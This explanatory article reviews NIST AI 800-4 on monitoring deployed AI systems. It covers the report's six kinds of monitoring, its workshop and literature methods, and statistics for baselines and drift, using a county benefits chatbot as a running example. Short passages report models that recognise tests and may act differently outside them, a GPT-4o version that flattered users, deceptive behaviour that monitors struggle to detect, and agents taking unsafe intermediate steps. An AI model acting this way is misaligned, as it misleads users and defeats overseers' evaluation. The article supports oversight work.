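# NIST AI 800-4: the US government's report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI systems

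## What is NIST AI 800-4, and what does it say?

NIST AI 800-4 is a US government report on the difficulty of monitoring AI systems once they are in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it on 9 March 2026, under the title "Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems". Its eight authors were NIST staff, most of them at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models and works with the companies that make them. Four of the eight had left NIST before the report came out.

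*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Its main finding is that people who work with AI agree that monitoring is needed but do not yet have good ways of doing it. Validated methods, shared terms and practical guidance are all scarce. The report sorts monitoring into six kinds and then lists, over nearly twenty pages, the problems that practitioners and researchers raised in the workshops or the papers.

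The report, published in March 2026, sets no rules for companies or agencies and recommends no method, product or threshold at which a system counts as faulty. In its announcement, *New Report*, NIST gives the aim as "to inform and spur future research" and invites comments by email. According to the report, practitioners had repeatedly asked for guidance. The report organizes and records their requests but does not provide that guidance.

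### NIST, CAISI and CAISSI

NIST is the part of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. It is not a regulator, so companies follow most of its computing publications because they find them useful or because a customer or contract requires it.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST in late 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name and mission for the institute. It stayed within NIST, which described it in a set of slides as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI (NIST, 2025). According to SSTI, an organisation that follows US innovation policy, the centre's tasks include developing guidelines for the security of AI systems, helping industry write voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with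 AI developers.

How much changed apart from the name was a matter of opinion. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson said this in the week of the announcement, before anyone could compare the centre's work under the two names. The monitoring project held its workshops in April and May 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and published its report nine months after the renaming.

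A second renaming followed in 2026. In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Donald Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI). The instruction covers websites, letters, reports and policy documents, but not statutes, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI to define SI, so the new term covers the same systems: any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Researchers and companies mostly use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so a reader who doesn't know the federal definition will misunderstand the term.

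CAISI accordingly became CAISSI. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes nearly the same mission as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the listed tasks involve evaluation, including testing what models can do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, assessing foreign systems, and searching for hidden backdoors. The list does not explicitly mention routine monitoring of, for example, a chatbot in a hospital or a tax office. The closest item is work on guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving security.

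NIST now issues new documents under the new name, including *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its November announcement of a draft on measuring how much AI increases what a person can do. But Giella found both the old and new terms on several departments' pages, and CAISSI's own page still credits CAISI with an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The March 2026 report predates the order, so readers looking for it should search for "AI" and "CAISI".

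### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers now commonly test a model before they release it, which is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. Government institutes sometimes do this too, as the American and British institutes did with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Rao and colleagues call this testing valuable and do not propose to replace it. They argue for monitoring because pre-deployment evaluation cannot cover everything.

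Most AI testing happens under controlled conditions. The testers choose the questions, write them clearly and ask them in a known order. Real users misspell words, paste in parts of documents, change the subject, and come back days later expecting the system to remember the conversation. A system that scores well in testing may still handle these situations badly.

Outputs also vary. A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Suppose a chat assistant gives a seriously wrong answer to one common question once in every 1,000 tries. A tester who asks that question 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the error (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). If the public then asks it 20,000 times a year, about 20 people get the wrong answer. Asking it about 3,000 times would give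 the tester a 95 per cent chance of catching the error at least once, but repeating a question doesn't reveal errors in answers to questions that nobody thought to test.

AI systems and the way people use them also change after testing. New groups of people start using a system, a law changes, a supplier updates the model, or staff find a purpose for it that the designers never had in mind. A test result describes the system and the test questions as they were on the day of the test. The model is also often only one component of a system that includes cloud servers, filters and outside tools. Rao and colleagues note that benchmarks, the standard question sets that testers rely on most, do not currently measure such combinations.

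Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently outside tests. If they do, even a realistic test could give misleading results.

NIST AI 800-4 cites failures that surfaced in use: invented citations in court filings, an airline held liable for its chatbot's bad advice to a passenger, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. These cases show that some faults get past testing. They don't show how often this happens, because news reports cover the striking failures and nobody counts the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

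Rao and colleagues derive three purposes for monitoring from this. The first is to confirm that a system works reliably and as expected under real conditions. The second is to track unforeseen outputs, whether they come from the model's own variability or from drift, which is a change over time in the system's inputs or in what counts as a correct answer. The third is to notice unexpected consequences when an organisation brings AI into a new or changing setting. Findings from monitoring should inform the system's design and the next round of tests before release.

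These purposes call for different kinds of work. To confirm that a system is reliable, somebody must first write down what "as expected" means, and the rest is largely counting. Unforeseen outputs and unexpected consequences are harder to find, because a preset measure catches only what someone thought to measure. Finding them takes people who read conversations, talk to users and follow up complaints. That may be why NIST AI 800-4 so often mentions field studies and incident monitoring as the methods on which practitioners want guidance.

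### What counts as monitoring

Rao and colleagues define their terms broadly. "Post-deployment" is the period after a system goes into "at least partial working operation", which includes a trial with thirty clerks in one office. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not. It includes both a dashboard that refreshes every minute and a single two-week study in which a researcher watches people use the system.

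The definition of monitoring is broad enough to include every kind of measurement, so it doesn't distinguish monitoring from an audit. People at the workshops asked what the difference was, and NIST AI 800-4 lists this as an open question.

NIST AI 800-4 covers AI systems and the components that interact with them directly. It leaves out the wider "AI ecosystem", including how many firms have adopted AI, how AI affects employment or growth, and how models spread between countries. The authors say they limited the scope to keep the work tractable. The report focuses mainly on generative systems, which produce text, images or code, and especially on the most advanced ones, though the authors consider its ideas relevant to older kinds of machine learning.

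### Older practice: DevOps and MLOps

Engineers monitored software long before they deployed language models. Traditionally, one team wrote a program and another ran it. By 2008 the industry was settling on DevOps, short for development and operations, which combines the two jobs and uses automated tests at each stage and constant measurement of the running service. DevOps engineers also practice "shifting left", which means moving quality checks earlier in the process, further left on the usual diagram, to find faults while they are easier to fix.

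A machine learning model can run without software faults while its predictions get worse, so MLOps, the corresponding practice for machine learning, adds automated checks on the model itself. For example, a bank that uses a model to flag suspicious payments checks whether this month's payments still resemble those the model learned from, and whether the flagged ones later prove fraudulent. Firms have since proposed "LLMOps" for large language models and "AgentOps" for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Vendors and open-source projects offer a growing range of tools under such names.

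Rao and colleagues argue that DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of what the more advanced systems require. When an ordinary program fails, engineers usually find a trace, such as an error code, a crash or a timed-out request. With a fraud model, they can compare its score with the outcome of an investigation. But a chat assistant that invents a deadline returns a fluent paragraph, on time and with no error code, and the reader may not suspect that anything is wrong.

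### The six kinds of monitoring

To clear up the confusion over terms, NIST AI 800-4 divides monitoring into six kinds, each with a guiding question. An invented example helps to tell them apart. A county benefits office puts a chat assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about housing and food support, looks up the status of applications, and passes difficult cases to a caseworker. The software company that built the underlying language model is the developer, and the office is the deployer because it uses the model in a service.

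Functionality monitoring means checking whether the system still works as intended. Every week, the office could ask the assistant the same 200 eligibility questions and count the answers that match those its caseworkers have agreed on. A fall from 188 correct answers to 171 would be a clear warning, though the office would still have to find out whether the model or the benefit rules had changed.

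Operational monitoring checks whether the system maintains consistent service across its infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and databases it runs on. The office could record how long claimants wait for a reply on Monday mornings, when demand is highest. This kind of monitoring is the closest to DevOps. It doesn't assess the content of replies, so a wrong answer delivered in half a second counts as good service.

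Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, including whether the system is transparent to its users and of high quality. One useful measure would be the share of conversations in which a claimant asks the same question again in different words. A correct answer can still fail to help a claimant understand, and the weekly 200 questions would not reveal this because the caseworkers who mark the answers already know the rules. One workshop participant described the target as "joint human-AI performance" over time.

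Security monitoring checks whether the system is secure against attacks and misuse. Because the assistant can look up applications, somebody will eventually try to get it to show them another person's file. The office could count these attempts and, more importantly, how many succeed.

Compliance monitoring checks whether the system follows the relevant regulations and directives. If the office's privacy rules require it to delete transcripts after ninety days, it can count how many older ones are still in storage. A workshop participant also mentioned compliance with the model supplier's acceptable-use policies, which a deployer typically accepts by contract.

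The last kind, large-scale impacts monitoring, addresses the most ambitious question of the six, whether the system promotes human flourishing. The benefits office could do a modest version of this by measuring how often the assistant tells eligible people that they don't qualify for support, and comparing the rates for English and Spanish speakers. A difference of one or two percentage points would go unnoticed in any single conversation, but over tens of thousands of conversations it could keep many households in one group from applying.

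This last kind of monitoring fits awkwardly within the scope of NIST AI 800-4, which excludes societal indicators, because human flourishing sounds like one. The formal definition reduces the conflict somewhat by limiting measurement to "system properties that have wide downstream impacts". Under that definition, the assistant's error rate for Spanish speakers is in scope because it is a property of the system, while the total of unclaimed benefits in the county is out of scope because it is a fact about the county. But the guiding question is much broader than the definition, since error rates can't show whether people are flourishing. The phrase "human flourishing" has a political source as well as a scientific one. NIST AI 800-4 cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which names human flourishing among its goals.

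Rao and colleagues designed the kinds to be largely separate but acknowledge that they overlap. If the benefits assistant shows one claimant another claimant's file, the office's security staff will count a successful attack and its lawyers will count a breach of privacy law. Both will be right, so the count of leaked files fits two kinds equally well. Functionality and human factors overlap too, since the guiding question for human factors includes "high quality", which is surely part of "working as intended" in the question for functionality. Rao and colleagues also note that measuring which of several models users prefer belongs partly under each.

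This is tolerable in a vocabulary, but it matters more when an organisation assigns each of the six kinds of monitoring to a different team, because a leak that falls under two kinds may be recorded in both teams' incident logs or in neither.

The kinds of monitoring also differ in what people find hard about them. NIST AI 800-4 observes that practitioners monitoring functionality mostly know what they want to measure but struggle with how to measure it. With compliance, the difficulty tends to be establishing what to check for. The benefits office would recognise both problems. It would want to count how many answers are correct, but somebody has to write the reference answers and keep them up to date. Counting old transcripts is easy once a lawyer has established which retention rule applies.

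### Gaps, barriers and open questions

Rao and colleagues sort the challenges they heard and read about into three types. A gap is an area that researchers and practitioners have explored too little or neglected. A barrier is a known obstacle to rigorous monitoring. An open question is one without an agreed answer.

In the benefits office, a gap would be a lack of research on how claimants change the way they ask for help once they get used to the assistant. The hours caseworkers must spend agreeing on the right answers to 200 questions are a barrier, a known problem that still gets in the way. An open question is whether to run those 200 questions weekly, monthly or after every update from the supplier.

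NIST AI 800-4 warns that these types overlap, and NIST itself has classified one challenge in two ways. The report treats the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems as a barrier, while NIST's announcement of the report lists it among the gaps, as a matter of "underexplored methods". Either label is defensible, but a gap calls for research, while a barrier may call for money, access or a change in the rules.

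Some challenges are specific to one kind of monitoring. NIST AI 800-4 sorts the others, which arise in every kind, into five groups.

| Group | Gaps | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted methods and tools | No trusted guidelines or standards | Monitoring depends on the use case; results are uncertain and variable; monitoring may infringe security and privacy |
| Visibility and transparency | Little direct view of a model's properties; immature sharing of information | None listed |
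| Pace of change | None listed | Technology shifts quickly; human-driven monitoring is hard to scale during rapid rollouts |
| Incentives and organisational culture | None listed | Competitive pressure against oversight; low priority for transparency across the industry; administrative burden |
| Resource requirements | None listed | Cost in money, computing power and staff; hiring and training of experts |

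The shared challenges consist of three gaps and ten barriers. This means people in the field can already name most of these problems, many of which are organisational, such as competition, paperwork, budgets and recruitment. The challenges specific to one kind of monitoring consist of eleven gaps and eight barriers, and five of those gaps fall under human factors. The counts are rough because the types overlap a lot, but they suggest that new research would do most to improve understanding of how people use these systems, and less to remove the obstacles that every operator shares.

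## How was the report made, and how much weight can it bear?

Those counts come from notes on three online workshops and excerpts from 87 papers, so their worth depends on whom NIST invited, what its staff read and how they sorted the results. Rao and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix. They started in April 2025 and excluded anything released after that June from the literature review, which left a nine-month gap before the report came out.

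### From five papers to 87

The review started from five "seed" papers that CAISI's specialists had recommended. Merlin Stein was the lead author of two of them. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) argues that neither governments nor AI companies understand how AI affects society once people use it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sets out what governments could do about this lack of understanding. Jacob Pratt co-wrote a third paper, for the non-profit Partnership on AI, on documenting the effects of large models. The other two cover government measurement of AI and regulatory oversight of language models after release. All five are policy papers rather than engineering papers on topics such as detecting drift.

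Staff worked backwards from these through reference lists and searched the web until they had 23 papers. A paper's reference list contains only older work that its authors knew and chose to cite, so this method tends to stay within one circle of authors. Stein and Pratt were also two of the three external reviewers the report thanks by name, so reviewers had written three of the five papers it started from. They were obvious people to ask in a small field, but they are badly placed to notice what the sample leaves out because their own writing shaped it.

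Staff drafted a first list of kinds of monitoring from the 23 papers. Separately, they gave the abstracts to three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked each to propose a classification, adding that "approximately 6 categories should be sufficient". Staff then reviewed and modified the human and machine versions to produce the draft for the large workshop. The published vocabulary has six kinds, but Rao and colleagues don't print what the models proposed or how many kinds the staff had drafted on their own, so readers can't tell whether the number came from the papers or from the prompt. This hardly matters for a working vocabulary, but it matters more when someone counts the problems under each kind, because splitting one kind in two would change the counts.

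Three workshops followed in April and May 2025. One brought together 33 federal employees, and another 26 invited experts from universities, civil society and industry. Both were listening sessions built around six questions, such as what people already monitored and what they would like to track even if nobody knew how. The third had 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with NIST. They came up with their own categories before seeing CAISI's draft, then checked the draft for omissions and duplicates. This order was a sensible precaution, since people who see a list first tend to stick to its categories.

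About 84 of the 157 described themselves as academic researchers, 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, 39 as third-party evaluators and 24 as computing or hosting providers. People could choose several roles, so the groups overlap. More than half were academics, and roughly a quarter put AI to use in products or services, fewer than a reader might expect from the word "practitioners". The executive summary lists model developers among the participants, but the appendix gives no number for them.

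The attendance figures don't quite match either. The three workshops had 216 attendees combined, but the appendix gives the total as "over 250". The acknowledgements mention experts from "10+" federal agencies, but a footnote names eight. No finding depends on these numbers.

After the workshops, staff added papers that attendees had suggested, ran further searches and followed more reference lists. They included sources that described monitoring in a real setting or advanced the science of measuring deployed systems, and reviewers kept doubtful cases. The sources include a Substack post, which is where several of the questions about how often to re-test a model come from.

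### Sorting the statements

Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by thematic coding, a standard social science method in which coders label each statement by subject and group statements with similar labels into themes. For example, one attendee asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The codebook, which defines each label and gives sample quotations, uses this question to illustrate functionality monitoring, because it concerns whether a system still works as intended. The body of the report lists it under the barrier "detecting performance degradation and drift". Since the attendee phrased it as a question, another coder could reasonably have classified it as an open question rather than a barrier.

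Researchers who want to know how far such choices depend on the coder have two people label the same statements independently, and then report how often they agreed, with a correction for luck. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of statements on which the coders agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 statements into six equally common kinds and agree on 80. Chance alone would give about 17 agreements, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or about 0.76, which most researchers would accept. If they agreed on only 50, kappa would fall to 0.40.

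Rao and colleagues give no measure of agreement between the two reviewers and don't explain how the two settled their differences. Some qualitative researchers would defend that, arguing that coding is interpretation and a score would make it look more precise than it is. That defence works for a report that only describes themes, but less well for one that counts the codes and draws a conclusion from the counts, as this one does with human factors. NIST calls the detection of deception a "barrier" in one place and a "gap" in another, which suggests that a second coder would have changed at least some of the labels.

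NIST AI 800-4 describes its coding as inductive, meaning that the themes emerge from the data, but this is only partly true. The draft categories existed before the large workshop, and the hosts of the smaller ones had asked separately about gaps, barriers and open questions. People asked about barriers will name some, so the division of the problems into gaps and barriers reflects the questions as well as the state of the field.

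Nobody recorded the sessions. The authors worked from hosts' notes and the chat log for the small workshops, and from shared documents in which attendees gave their feedback for the large one. They call the quotations near-verbatim. Wording that attendees typed themselves is probably exact, but the report doesn't distinguish it from wording that a host took down. The quotations are also anonymous and don't include job titles, so readers can't tell whether five complaints about cost came from five organizations or from one person.

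### Are human factors really under-explored?

Rao and colleagues chart the coding results by kind of monitoring. Operations and compliance took up a smaller share of both the workshop statements and the literature. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and the reverse was true of security.

The two halves of the chart use different units, so their shares aren't directly comparable. The workshop half counts statements, so an attendee who made six remarks about users added six. The literature half counts papers with at least one relevant excerpt, so a paper with thirty passages about users added only one, and could also add one to every other category. A small share also doesn't prove that a topic is neglected. Server monitoring may have come up less because engineers have done it for decades and have fewer complaints about it.

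NIST AI 800-4 suggests, based on the chart and the long list of human factors problems, that human factors monitoring could be "relatively underexplored". The caution is needed because the list has six entries for human factors and five for functionality, so merging two of the six would remove the difference. Three of the six are closely related, covering limited understanding of what users intend, how they behave and who they are. The report gives only one quoted remark each for the entries on users' characteristics and neglected telemetry.

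The search method could also explain the shortage of papers. Research on how people use computers has its own conferences and vocabulary, so a search that starts from five policy papers may miss it. NIST AI 800-4 itself quotes a warning by Kemell and colleagues that useful work on monitoring may exist but be "simply framed differently".

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) provide better support for the inference in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources. They found that operators widely monitor drift, delays and error rates, while effects on users and business goals get less attention. Few of the monitoring methods in their sample used human feedback as an input. The gap in human factors is therefore probably real, but the NIST chart adds little evidence for it.

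### Comparison with a systematic search

Naveed and colleagues also started from seed papers, but used their ten to build and test a search formula. They ran it in four academic databases, on a preprint server and on Google, and found 7,186 records. After they removed duplicates, two authors independently screened the rest, first by title and abstract and then in full, which left 60 sources. They found 34 more by following citations backwards and forwards. Because they published the formula and the criteria, someone else could repeat the search, which is not possible with a collection that grew from colleagues' suggestions and Google alerts.

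They also counted how many sources reported each problem. The table sets some of their counts beside the nearest entry in NIST AI 800-4.

| Problem | Sources reporting it, out of 94 | Nearest entry in NIST AI 800-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which component caused a fault | 31 | Fragmented logging (partial match) |
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | Hiring and training experts; open questions on who monitors |
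| Choosing between aims such as coverage and cost | 19 | Open questions on scope and cadence (partial match) |
| Opaque or unpredictable models | 17 | Lack of direct visibility into model properties |
| Missing or late ground truth | 15 | Missing high-quality ground truth datasets |
| Badly set thresholds and too many alerts | 15 | Establishing baselines and thresholds |
| No accepted standards | 9 | Lack of trusted guidelines or standards |

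The most common problem in the systematic review is finding the cause of a wrong answer, which may lie in the source data, the model, a search tool or the application around it. The NIST report has no separate entry for this problem. It mainly concerns the people who receive alerts, who were probably a minority at the workshops. The absence of standards, which comes first in NIST's list of shared challenges, appears in fewer than one in ten of the 94 sources.

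These figures also need caution. The 94 sources cover all machine learning, including older fraud and recommendation models, so they are not a like-for-like sample. Naveed and colleagues' search for problems included 39 websites for monitoring tools, and vendors have more reason to mention faults their products can trace than standards their products may not meet. The number of mentions is also a poor guide to how serious a problem is. Only four sources reported gaps in monitoring for fairness and ethics, and Naveed and colleagues say this may reflect narrow attention rather than a solved problem.

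The two reviews agree on the NIST report's main finding, that validated methods are scarce, and the systematic review has better evidence for it. Of 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine had an evaluation on a live system. The sources on generative AI were weaker. Of those 50, 46 were not academic publications and 33 were tool websites.

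### What an entry on the list means

A problem is on NIST's list because at least one attendee or author raised it. NIST doesn't say how many did, or how much harm the problem causes. Several attendees and about a dozen papers support the entry on the lack of standards, while only one paper supports the entry on the difficulty of tracking indirect costs, such as human labour. Both entries look the same in the summary tables, so a reader who wants to know how well supported a problem is has to count the quotations in the text. Some reference numbers are wrong, so it is best to look up the quotations by author. For instance, the number printed beside López-Dávila's paper on risk standards leads to Stein and Dunlop.

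The method is still good for finding and naming problems. One credible account is enough to establish that a difficulty exists somewhere, and open discussion brings out difficulties that seldom reach a journal. One attendee complained that months could pass before an organisation cleared a field study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. Another couldn't tell which AI services staff were using on their personal devices. A search formula would be unlikely to find either remark, and both are useful to anyone planning to monitor an AI system because they show where a plan can fail.

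The June 2025 cutoff matters less for entries on tight budgets and slow approvals, which change little from year to year, than for statements about what tools can do, which go out of date quickly. Rao and colleagues quote a warning from Manheim and colleagues that standards written today are "unlikely to be sufficient in a year". Rao and colleagues had to use the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI developers disclose, because the 2025 edition appeared after the cutoff. AI agents come up in many entries, but the report has no separate section on them. By November 2026, Naveed and colleagues were treating agents as a separate layer, where an operator has to track the plan, the memory and each use of a tool, because an agent can take an unsafe step and still give a correct final answer.

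### An earlier classification

In 2024, Stein and colleagues divided the subject differently, by who holds the information. The company that hosts a model usually knows which applications and industries use it. The developer of an application knows what people do with it. Information about incidents and wider effects often has to come from outside observation, such as surveys or news reports.

In the county benefits office example, the language model's host would know how much traffic the assistant generates, and the office would have the conversations. Neither would know that a family had given up on applying, though a survey of residents might show it. The authors call their approach "interconnected" because they want governments to combine these sources of information. If the conversations show the assistant quoting the wrong income limit, and the survey shows eligible families dropping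 out, together they suggest that the error is causing families to drop out and that correcting it would help.

The six kinds of monitoring in NIST AI 800-4 suit an organisation dividing up the work on its own system, while the 2024 scheme suits a government deciding what to ask for and from whom. The 2024 scheme also covers matters that NIST leaves out, such as the use of AI by industry and region, employment and income disparity. Stein and colleagues list nine kinds of data that governments could start requesting, with the use and drawbacks of each and, for all but one, a precedent from elsewhere. For example, numbers of refused requests and closed accounts would help to measure misuse, but companies that had to report them might be tempted to detect less of it. The suggestions rest on analogies with fields such as medicines and payments, and Stein and colleagues say that somebody still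 has to assess which forms of monitoring work.

NIST hoped its vocabulary would give the field a common language, but other schemes are still in use. A month after the NIST report, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) used the three-part division from 2024. Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring by five layers of a system, from data preparation to the business application.

### Should NIST have published problems without guidance?

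The report has drawn little public reaction. The trade outlet Executive Gov summarised it, and sustained criticism is hard to find. Comments that readers have emailed to NIST don't appear to be public. By contrast, NIST issued a sister document, NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as a draft and sought comments until 31 March 2026.

There is a reasonable argument for listing challenges without recommending solutions. Advice needs evidence, and there isn't much, since only nine of the 78 sources are live evaluations. Customers write NIST publications into contracts, so a premature recommendation could oblige companies to spend money on checks that don't work. The right monitoring also depends heavily on how a system is used, so a threshold that suits a benefits assistant may be useless for a tool that reads X-rays.

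But people at the workshops had asked for guidance, and some of them can't wait for the research. A company with a legal duty to monitor has to act now, even without a validated method. Gauci's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a legal commentary from Malta, relates the report to the gap between regulation and technical capability.

NIST could also have offered some provisional guidance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) draws monitoring guidelines from international standards, EU law and NIST's earlier work. Under these guidelines, monitoring should last from deployment until the system is retired, with more frequent and more detailed checks for riskier systems. Operators should reset their thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes, and people should review the most serious alerts. The guidelines address questions that Rao and colleagues list as open, including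 whether monitoring should depend on risk and how to combine automated with human checks. The advice is thin, since "more frequent" could mean daily or monthly, but a small office with no monitoring plan could start from it.

NIST offered provisional practices for voluntary use in its draft on benchmarks, even though its announcement of the draft described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge." It could have done the same for monitoring and clearly marked where the evidence was weak. At the very least, NIST could have published the number of attendees and papers that mentioned each problem. It had already coded the statements, and the numbers would have helped researchers and funders decide where to start.

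## How can an operator tell that a deployed system has got worse?

To tell whether a system has got worse, an operator needs a record of how well it worked before. One attendee at NIST's workshops asked, "Were performance baselines established?", and Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds among the gaps in functionality monitoring. The statistical methods for comparing past and current performance are old and well understood, but they are harder to apply to a language model because somebody has to decide which answers are correct, and because the system, its users and the rules it explains all keep changing.

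### Baselines and thresholds

Suppose caseworkers at the county benefits office read a random sample of the assistant's real conversations in the months after launch and judge 92 per cent of the answers correct. That figure is the office's baseline. The office also needs a threshold, which is how far accuracy can fall before somebody must act.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe two ways to set one. The operator can compare the system with its own past by testing one hypothesis against another:

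H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Here M₀ is the system's accuracy (or some other measure) at the baseline, M₁ is its accuracy now, and τ is the largest fall the operator will tolerate. The operator can instead test whether M₁ still meets a fixed minimum, whatever the baseline was. The two tests can give different results. An assistant whose accuracy drops from 97 to 93 per cent fails the first test if the operator tolerates a fall of only two points, but passes the second if the minimum is 90 per cent.

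No formula sets τ, and Dolin and colleagues leave it to people who know what counts as a meaningful drop in their field. The choice of measure also depends on how the system is used. Telling an eligible family that they don't qualify does more harm than telling an ineligible family to apply, because a caseworker will reject the ineligible family's application, but nobody will notice that the eligible family never applied. An overall accuracy of 92 per cent wouldn't show whether the more harmful error had become more common.

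One workshop attendee complained that every use needs its own logic for producing metrics, which makes it hard to build monitoring into a shared platform. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial solution. Each operator gives every interaction a score that suits the use, then applies the same alarm rule as other operators to the series of scores. The operator still has to define a correct answer, but doesn't have to devise the statistical method.

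Measuring accuracy on two sets of questions also helps. The office's list of 200 eligibility questions stays the same from week to week, so a lower score suggests that the system has got worse or the reference answers are out of date. A random sample of live conversations reflects what people are asking now. If accuracy falls on the live sample but holds on the fixed list, people are probably asking different questions.

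Even the fixed list gives a slightly different score each time, because the model's answers vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even at the setting that should always choose the most likely word. If the assistant gets 20 of the 200 questions right only half the time, its score will commonly move by two or three between runs, even when nothing is wrong. The office should run the list several times at the start to see how much the score normally varies. A later fall from 188 to 185 is then probably normal variation, but a fall to 171 needs an explanation.

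### When the questions change and when the answers change

Statisticians write P(X) for the distribution of inputs and P(Y|X) for the distribution of correct answers given an input. Either can drift, and the two kinds of drift require different checks.

If a factory closes and hundreds of people who have never claimed before write to the assistant, P(X) changes. Dolin and colleagues call this covariate shift. The rules are the same, but the assistant now gets questions that it may handle badly. If the legislature raises the income limit from $2,000 a month to $2,200, P(Y|X) changes, which is called concept drift. A claimant who earns $2,100 asks the same question as last year, but the right answer has changed from no to yes.

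An operator can detect a change in P(X) without any labels, meaning verdicts on what the correct answer was. It is enough to compare a sample of old messages with a sample of new ones. For text, software first turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. One of the tests that Dolin and colleagues recommend for such data is the maximum mean discrepancy:

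MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The function k measures how similar two messages are, x and x′ are old messages, and y and y′ are new ones. If both samples come from the same distribution, an old message resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the result is close to zero. The test is less likely to detect a real change when it takes a long list of numbers to represent each message, as it does for text. It can also flag a harmless change, such as the yearly rush of questions about tax forms.

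A test that uses only inputs cannot detect a change in P(Y|X), however many messages the office collects, because the messages look the same as before. Someone has to supply the new correct answers. When the law changes, the office knows the date in advance and can update its reference answers that day. A gradual change in how caseworkers interpret a rule has no set date, so the office can detect it only by collecting new labels.

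Some methods try to estimate harm without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one called D3M, which uses disagreement between models to separate harmful shifts in the data from harmless ones. It worked on image and healthcare data, although its detection rate varied from run to run, and its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. A method like this can't help with the new income limit, because models that all learned the old rule will agree on the wrong answer.

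Labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to Dolin and colleagues, and Rao and colleagues quote the remark in support of their own entry on missing ground truth. But Dolin and colleagues write only about predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk, and leave language models to future work. The problem is worse for language models because nobody routinely finds out whether a paragraph of advice was right, whereas a hospital eventually learns whether a patient had the disease.

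The division into P(X) and P(Y|X) also works only if the system itself stays the same. A deployed service includes software around the model file, and that software changes constantly. In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had declined since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changed and that the company saw nowhere "where drift could happen", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded on his blog (Willison (2024)). Anthropic's failures in 2025 came from the software around the model file.

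### How many answers somebody must check

Suppose the office wants to know whether accuracy has fallen from 92 per cent to 89. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the fall if it is real. If the baseline is known exactly, the number of answers to label is:

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The formula gives a sample size of about 560 for p₀ = 0.92 and p₁ = 0.89, using the standard values z_α = 1.645 for the false alarm rate and z_β = 0.842 for the power. Because the difference between p₀ and p₁ is squared in the denominator, halving the fall that the office wants to detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs.

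| What the office wants to know | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|
| Has accuracy fallen from a known 92% to 89%? | 560 |
| The same, when the baseline is also an estimate | 1,180 in each period |
| Has it fallen by more than a tolerated one point, if it is really at 89%? | 1,350 |
| Has it fallen from a known 92% to 91%? | 4,700 |

A weekly sample of 200 is too small, because it would catch the fall to 89 per cent in any one week only about 44 per cent of the time. A decline that affects only a smaller group is even harder to detect. If a tenth of claimants write in Spanish, a random sample needs 5,600 answers to contain 560 of theirs, so the office would do better to sample Spanish conversations separately. Dolin and colleagues propose a test for changes in where errors fall as well as in how many there are, which can detect a decline in one group while the average holds steady. They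 list identifying the affected group as an open problem.

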